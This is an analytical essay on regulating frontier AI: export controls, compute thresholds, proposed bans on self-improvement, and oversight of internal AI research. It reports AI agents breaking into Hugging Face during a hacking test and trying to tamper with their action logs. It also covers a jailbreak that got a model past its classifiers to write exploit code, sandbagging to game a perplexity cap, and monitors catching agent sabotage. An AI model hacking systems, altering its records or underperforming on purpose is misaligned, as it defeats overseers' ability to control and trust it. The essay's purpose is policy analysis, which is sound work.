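The Commerce Department published a rule on 16 November 2026 to close the rental route. It took effect three days later as an "interim final rule", so the public could comment only afterwards. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

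The rule restricts remote access indirectly, although some coverage described it as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who ships or transfers the chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Suppliers would therefore need licences to sell the chips to a data centre in Malaysia with a large Chinese customer. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that a later change of use can also require a licence, for example if a data centre buys chips for local banks and then rents them to a Chinese laboratory.

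The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 16,000 units.

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

The rule therefore begins to apply at about 750 H100s. For the newer B200 the figure is about 330.

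A cluster of 750 H100s is small for a frontier developer. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training, the cluster performs about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take just over a year, and a run of 10^26 would take more than ten years. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold therefore can't train a frontier model from scratch at one rented site in a useful amount of time.

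A company below the threshold can still run a great many experiments. The threshold counts computing at a single data centre or at several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to work as a unified whole. A company could apparently stay under it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, but it would suit hundreds of separate small tests. If small experiments are enough to keep software improving, as Chan and colleagues think possible, the rule may do less to slow AI-driven research.

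Data centres that already supplied more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The United States can't switch off chips already running in Johor, but it can block exports of replacements. That threat is serious for a company that expects to buy the next generation of Nvidia hardware, but much weaker for one that plans to run its present chips until they wear out.

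The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials consider diversion likely. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these countries if their suppliers file reports. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, needs no licence under the new data-centre requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that these systems do not pose the same security threat. The exemption is sensible but hard to police, since the chips that run recommender systems can also train AI models.

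On the same day, the government formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The rule had created a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and an export classification for the weights of certain AI models. The repeal removed the classification as well, so export policy now focuses more on hardware and less on model weights.

Because the rule applies when chips are shipped overseas, it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents computing inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over remote access. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the bill would probably hold back American innovation as well as foreign rivals. Cloud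 companies would have to verify their customers' identities, and some would lose business. The November rule has already caused losses, with SemiAnalysis counting $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since it appeared.

### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported delays at two leading Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, citing people familiar with the matter (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. It hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing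 abroad.

The rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain why GLM-5.5 was already late. One of the sources attributed part of that delay to American companies' safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. Constantin reported in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) that Moonshot has responded to those safeguards by switching from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to Google's and Meta's. The effect of the chip rule on both companies is still a forecast by insiders, who have some reason to complain about the rule. The forecast for Moonshot also assumes that the company will lose all foreign computing, but the rule allows a data centre to supply several hundred chips without a licence.

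Three days before the report, Z.ai released a different model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that proves true in use, Z.ai has used better software to make up for some of the hardware it lacks. Chip controls don't prevent that kind of progress, and a shortage of chips makes it more valuable.

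The delays matter outside China because Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their models. Slowing their training also postpones when anyone in the world can download the resulting models, which no later stage of enforcement can do as easily. But a delay of six or twelve months is useful only if somebody uses the time, and the rule gives American companies a longer lead without requiring them to use it for safety.

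### Compute thresholds in European and American law

Export controls limit who can buy the hardware. Compute thresholds instead attach duties to a developer once it has done a certain amount of training, wherever the chips came from. For an ordinary language model, the amount is approximately

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. A developer has to choose N and D before it starts, so it knows the total in advance. Nobody can say in advance how well the model will do on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge.

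Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can try to persuade the Commission that the model is less dangerous than the amount of computation suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users.

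California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its training threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A developer above that threshold must publish information about a new model before releasing it. If the developer also has annual revenue of more than $500 million, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

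None of these laws requires permission to start a training run. They use a threshold to determine which developers must give the public some information and take some precautions. A government that wanted to stop runs could use the same threshold to determine which runs need a licence, but setting it wrongly would then do much more harm.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms cut the computation a given ability requires about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need

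10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

in two years. This is far below California's threshold and also below the European one. The threefold annual gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate is slower but has the same effect a little later.

| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold gain a year | Time on 750 H100s, sixfold gain | Operations needed, threefold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | more than 10 years | 10^26 |
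| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.8 years | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 18 days | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The third column shows the same calculation for the export rule. If the sixfold rate continues and the developer knows the better methods, a number of rented chips that is too small to reproduce a frontier model today would, within two years, be enough to reproduce one of today's frontier models. It would still be too small to match the frontier models of that time.

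Evidence from inside one company suggests that American thresholds already exclude important models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan also thought that algorithmic progress had contributed most of the recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A regulator relying on those estimates could therefore have wrongly concluded that the law covered some models. A developer falls under California's law if it has one model above the threshold, but the law's duties for each new frontier model would not apply to models trained with less compute. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high and probably covers more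 of these models.

Regulators could update the threshold regularly, as the European Commission has the power to do, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced developers, it should rise as they build larger models, or it will soon cover dozens of ordinary companies. Covering every model with a particular dangerous ability would instead require lowering it sixfold a year. After five years at that rate it would stand at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which a single H100 could perform in about a year, and a licensing system can't operate at that level. A compute threshold therefore works for a while as a way to find the first developer to reach an ability, but not the many that reach it later with far less compute.

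The law also has a gap on self-improvement, because it counts the operations used to train a model but not the computing that copies of the model later use to run experiments and write code for a successor. That later computing may be the better sign that self-improvement is speeding up.

### Capability and company size as triggers

A law could instead apply when a model passes a test, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish or completing a research project without help. This targets the abilities people fear, however little computing went into the model, and the trigger doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve. But no one can test a model until it is built, and by then the developer may already have a dangerous system on its servers. Tests can also miss an ability that appears only with better tools or more attempts, and a developer that will face costly duties if its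 model passes has little reason to look hard for such abilities.

Revenue is much easier to verify, because companies already have auditors. California's $500 million revenue threshold spares universities and small firms from the heavier duties, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate how a model was made. But it would work badly for a start-up such as Recursive, which could spend billions of dollars from investors on research before it had anything to sell. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company.

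These triggers fail at different times, so it makes sense to combine them. Regulators can use computing and spending to identify early which projects deserve attention, then use test results to decide which duties apply. The EU comes closest to this, since the Commission can exempt a model above the 10^25 threshold or cover one below it.

### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's objections

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed another kind of limit, on how far AI systems may exceed human ability. AI companies would agree on a series of these limits, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text,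 as the measure.

To compute it, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and raising that probability to one in four would lower the perplexity to 4, so a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it usually falls smoothly as models get larger and their training improves. It would reflect gains from better algorithms that a count of operations would not show, and a tester can measure it during training with little computation.

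Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but raised objections that seem serious. One is that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. A modern model first learns to predict text and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning can make the model far better at programming or research without making it better at predicting text.

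A cap on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which is Kaplan's second objection. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving prediction and put its spare computing power into reinforcement learning, which the cap doesn't cover. This shift would work against efforts to slow self-improvement, because reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answers, as it often can in AI research.

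Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A company could, for instance, adjust the version it submits so that it predicts slightly worse but does everything else just as well. The result also depends on the test text, since a model might predict computer code unusually well and novels poorly. Rules about the test text would help with that, but deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out unless an outsider can inspect the training.

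Perplexity is also hard to relate to human ability. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, including models that could do very little else. No particular perplexity marks the point where a system equals a good researcher, so the companies would have to find the limits by comparing perplexity with tests of real work. They might as well use those tests directly, and keep perplexity as an early warning that a new model needs testing.

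### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go well beyond thresholds and agreed limits by prohibiting AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026, and it has not become law. The ban would be permanent, and a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

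Until that department existed and had written safety rules, the development of advanced AI would stop. Afterwards, companies would have to submit a plan before developing a system and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public. The plan requirement would give officials a role before training as well as before release. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists some of the "precursor characteristics" that would bring a system under the ban before it became superintelligent. They include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

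Precursors are meant to let officials act before anyone has built a superintelligence. If a law prohibits only superintelligence itself, officials can't enforce it until one exists, which is too late. But the traits on the list have already appeared. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) makes this objection in its title. Current models sometimes deceive people in tests. Many can give at least some help with chemistry relevant to weapons, and an AI agent that edits its own instructions is arguably modifying its functions. Read literally, the list could cover much of what companies now sell.

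Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and has spoken enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. Those statements describe the bill's intention, but a court would look at its definitions. The sponsors could answer the objection better by setting a threshold, for example by covering only models that help a novice with a weapon substantially more than existing sources do. The bill would then need capability tests again, with all their difficulties. The sponsors could also accept the objection and say that today's systems are dangerous enough to ban. Sanders comes close to this position, arguing that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build more advanced products if they admit they are losing control.

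The phrase "modify its own functions" is also too narrow, because the usual research loop builds a new model and leaves the old one unchanged. A company running such a loop could argue that no system in the loop had modified itself.

Opponents in the technology industry have also resisted a domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department towards an agreement, but the American pause would take effect without one. In Conitzer's terms, the sponsors are betting that the danger is large enough to justify holding back alone, or that the United States can persuade China by going first. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Some groups that want regulation have not backed the bill either. Brendan Steinhauser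 of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

In November, Casar named a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. It would leave most current products alone and target the process that could give everyone less time to respond. It would need a definition that distinguishes a prohibited research loop from a programmer using an AI assistant, at companies where AI already writes most of the code.

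## Oversight of AI research done by AI inside a company

Officials would have to enforce a ban like Casar's inside AI companies, where a new model may spend months helping to build its successor before the public can use it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only internally gets no customer complaints, outside testing or study by competitors, so a regulator learns only what the company discloses. The internal version may also be more dangerous than the public one. Companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and they may let a model read private code, run programs on company servers and launch training runs.

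*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep their best research models internal and a fifth expected public release. The usual reasons given for keeping them internal were competition and scarce chips. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by renting the chips to customers. The main argument for release was that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors. So far the leading companies have mostly used a model internally first and sold it later.

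### How much of the research AI already does

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues note that this share rose at Anthropic from only a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. But a model can write a lot of code for experiments that lead nowhere, and a person may still have chosen every experiment.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, used economic models to estimate the effect on research. They all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality.

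In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic also tried to measure research tasks directly, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The share of Anthropic's research at this level rose from about 1% in March to 26% in August. No measured work was fully autonomous.

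The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, described how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. A regulator would want people to check a sample, because Claude was rating work done by Claude. The 26% figure also doesn't measure the quality of the work or show whether the other 74% includes the most important decisions.

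OpenAI measures how much its researchers use AI agents. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.

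An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of skilled work, however, because an agent can spend all day on an approach that fails. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but the company had many more chips by then, so AI can't account for the whole increase.

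### METR's estimate of the speed-up

A government most needs to know whether models are improving faster, and none of these figures measures that. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data for released and unreleased models, along with computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

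Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so work on vaguer problems may have sped up less. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

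The assessment also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In the public edition of its August risk report, Anthropic described the gain from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a confidential edition, which METR read, it put the central estimate just below 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic considered this figure more likely too high than too low, but said the true one might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but most readers would probably have imagined a figure well short of 2.

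In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a law attached duties to such a threshold, it would therefore matter a great deal who calculated whether a model had crossed it. Surveying staff is not a good substitute for that calculation. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

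### The Hugging Face incident

A model can also harm outsiders before its developer releases it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were internal systems taking a test of hacking ability. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Government inspectors would rely on such records, so a company would need to store them where its agents can't change them.

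On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training programs. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

OpenAI's incident is only indirect evidence about self-improvement, because the agents were taking a hacking test, not doing AI research. But research agents also have access to valuable systems, and they often need more access than a test requires. Anthropic described three real-world incidents from its own cybersecurity tests in July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in August. Rules that apply only once a model is released would not have prevented any of this.

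### What current law reaches

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with internal use most directly, according to Kwon and Casper, who examined the law as of January 2026. Both require large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. Developers must review these assessments when they decide to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". They must also send officials a confidential quarterly summary of their internal-use assessments.

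Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to how many hours the model is used, how many other systems it is connected to, or how much staff rely on its work. A company whose AI leads a quarter of its research could hardly deny extensive use, but it could dispute when the use became extensive, which matters if progress is fast.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers AI used only inside a company depends on how several provisions fit together. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which suggests that internal systems count. For general-purpose models, though, it refers only to placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper address this gap with one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that guide interpretation), which treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exemption for scientific research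 probably wouldn't apply to a company that uses AI to develop commercial products. This reading seems reasonable but remains untested.

| Law or bill | What officials learn about internal use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Quarterly risk summaries, and incident reports within 15 days | A register of developers, and any way to verify the summaries |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Quarterly risk summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | Protection for whistleblowers, and any way to verify the summaries |
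| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of the company's safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on models that the company has not placed on the market |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | Code, training data and weights, if officials ask for them | A way to find out whom to ask, and a penalty that applies before release |

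Under the federal bill, officials could demand almost anything from a covered developer, but they may not know that a developer is covered until they have seen the information they would demand. A company could run a very capable internal system for years without officials noticing.

Most of these rules also assume that a product stays roughly the same between assessments. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March its abilities may be very different, but if the company judges each change to be minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything before the next quarterly summary. Faster research makes this worse, because at the doubled pace that METR estimated, a quarterly summary covers six months of progress at the old rate.

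Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. They draw on Kwon and Casper and on Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (June 2026).

### Standard indicators

The least demanding remedy is to make every company report the same things. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 indicators and picked out four as promising for confidential reports to governments:

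- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as which training runs to start
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour
- how the company divides its computing among research activities
- how much of its research budget goes on computing instead of people

A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers would report a computing share of 75%. This share should rise as AI replaces staff, but it would also rise if the company bought more chips for a larger training run. The indicators are therefore more useful in combination. If AI takes part in more major decisions while its work also contains more defects, the company probably has too little oversight. Spending data would also help economists estimate the returns to research effort, which they now infer from published papers.

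Anthropic already publishes some figures on oversight. One monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or at least 20,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read roughly the 50 most serious. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot of bad behavior. To find out which, a company can instruct an agent to attempt sabotage and count how often the monitor catches it. This catch rate is another of the 14 indicators.

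Companies seem fairly willing to accept mandatory reporting. OpenAI says that the law should require it and its competitors to track their progress towards self-improvement publicly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Deciding how to act on the reported numbers is harder, because nobody has settled what value of any indicator should make a company stop.

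### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a test, with a built-in consequence, of whether the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research understand it. Independent auditors follow the company's work and choose a contribution to study, such as a new training method or the conclusion of an experiment. They then question the people who directed the work and accepted the result, even if hundreds of agents produced it. The meeting resembles a thesis defence, and the people being questioned are not allowed to use AI.

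The team must know the design and behaviour of the code thoroughly and be familiar with the main findings. This knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as someone understands each important part. The auditors then grade the team. If it fails, it must pause development of the contribution, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

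Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood it less well than those who did not, and were not much faster. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people made fewer review comments per line.

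But a team can understand its code without knowing how the trained model will behave. The audit requires only a limited understanding of the model's inner workings, because nobody in the industry has more than that, so a team could pass every audit and still build something dangerous. The audits would probably also slow research down, since people can absorb only so much in a week. Someone who worries about self-improvement may see that as a benefit, but a company whose competitors don't hold such audits will see it mainly as a disadvantage.

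### Auditors who work inside the company

Chan and colleagues suggest placing auditors or supervisors permanently inside certain AI companies. As precedents, they cite American nuclear regulators, who keep inspectors at power plants, and the federal office that supervises national banks. A resident auditor could read logs, question staff and watch decisions as the company makes them, instead of waiting for a quarterly summary.

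Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams' access. This would be much better than a short visit, but an auditor there by invitation is in a weak position. METR, for example, saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted but could not publish it. An inspector with a legal duty of secrecy could at least pass such evidence to the government.

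A government agency would also struggle to hire auditors, because few people can judge frontier research and AI companies pay most of them far more than the agency could. An auditor with access to several companies would be an attractive target for spies.

### Isolated test environments

After the Hugging Face incident, an obvious precaution is to run dangerous tests on an "air-gapped" network, one with no connection to any other. Chan and colleagues propose requiring this for certain tests and uses of automated research systems. Air-gapping would make it much harder for agents to reach the internet or for anyone to steal the model's weights remotely.

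Isolation suits a hacking test better than everyday research, because research agents need up-to-date code, data and large numbers of chips. A company could isolate its whole research cluster, but staff would work more slowly and might look for ways around the barrier. The results also have to leave the cluster eventually, so someone still has to check them. An air gap will not stop staff from unknowingly carrying out a flaw that an AI system has hidden in the code or training data for its successor.

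### Pausing a research workload

Chan and colleagues also propose that governments work with AI companies and data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research workloads. A workload is a job running on a set of chips, such as a training run or a batch of experiments. The operator can stop it without shutting down the data centre or interrupting service to customers.

OpenAI's records show what a company may do with the idle chips. On 7 August 2026, early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to allow work on that model only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing devoted to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. Let A be Astra's original share and B the share of the other models:

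0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

The net loss was 0.15 × 0.592 × A, or about 0.09A, out of a total of about 3.9A. OpenAI's total computing for this kind of work therefore fell by only about 2%.

The restriction still achieved OpenAI's aim of moving a risky model into safer surroundings, but it hardly reduced the amount of research. A government that wanted to slow self-improvement would have to limit the total computing used for AI research, or specify what the company may do with chips freed by a restriction. It would also need someone who can distinguish research from other work on the same machines, and a resident auditor could do this much better than an official at a distance.

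### The Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed combining several of these tools in one law, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) described the bill on 29 September, when Khanna had not yet introduced it. The description comes from a summary Khanna gave CNBC, so the bill's wording could settle some of the questions below.

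The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would apply until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license both training and deployment, and set standards for test environments, air gaps and kill switches. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier company and report directly to the agency. Employees who disable safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system.

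Unlike the Sanders and Casar bill, this bill would allow self-improvement to resume under licence. Its auditors would have the legal backing that METR lacked. Its clearest provision covers shutdown controls, because a company can log every change to them and an inspector can read the log. The ban on models that "recursively self-improve" is much vaguer and seems to leave the same loophole as the phrase "modify its own functions" in the Sanders and Casar bill.

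The agency's oversight would also depend on whether "deployment" includes internal use. If it doesn't, a company could train a model under a licence and then use it for research without a further licence. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which keeps its task manageable, but it might miss a start-up devoted to self-improvement.

### Where ordinary coding ends and self-improvement begins

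The main objection to any ban is that nobody can draw a clear line between forbidden self-improvement and ordinary programming with an AI assistant. Many of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed raised some version of this objection. Yet Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, although Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 in the study's own chart. The interviewees disagreed about whether "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response, were a good idea.

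One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a score on a programming test is easy to check, but a model could reach it without speeding up research. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure it. Others thought that enforcement would require intolerable surveillance, or that a limit would come too early or too late.

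The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have had unusually strong views. The interviews also took place before most of the automation described above. Events since then partly support the sceptics. If a law had been passed in 2025, it might well have set its threshold at AI writing most of a company's code. Anthropic passed that threshold within a year or so without a catastrophe, and the law would have stopped a good deal of harmless work.

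A legislature could instead base duties on the share of a company's research that AI leads, for example by imposing them once that share exceeds a quarter. Anthropic would have passed that threshold by August 2026, according to its own figures. But a company could stay below the threshold by having a person step in halfway through each task, which would change the task's classification from "AI leads" to "AI collaborates" without changing much else.

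The objection to reporting and inspection is much weaker. An auditor doesn't need to decide whether a piece of work counts as self-improvement before reading the logs, and a comprehension audit applies equally to code that people wrote. Almost all the interviewees favoured some form of transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. But transparency alone doesn't stop anything, so a government would still need the power to act on what it learned.

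A law could create that power without defining self-improvement by regulating particular actions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies keep lists of what their AI systems may do without human approval. The law could require a named person to approve certain items on such a list, for example starting a large training run, giving an agent access to new systems or changing the software that monitors it. Inspectors could check this fairly easily from the logs. However, a person who approved hundreds of requests a day without understanding them would still comply, so the rule would work much better alongside comprehension audits.

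## Testing and withdrawing a model that stays on its developer's servers

Officials can also intervene after a model is released, and with a hosted model they can do so for as long as the developer sells access. The United States first did this in June 2026, when a single letter to Anthropic made two of the world's most capable models unavailable to every customer. One of them stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Much of the later debate about testing concerns whether a government should be able to do this again, and by what procedure.

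### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block what look like requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who evaded them slightly would still get nothing dangerous.

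Researchers at Amazon found a way around these safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, Amazon reportedly shared its findings with the Trump administration, and the White House became concerned about China's access to the technology.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers that day. The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After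 Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

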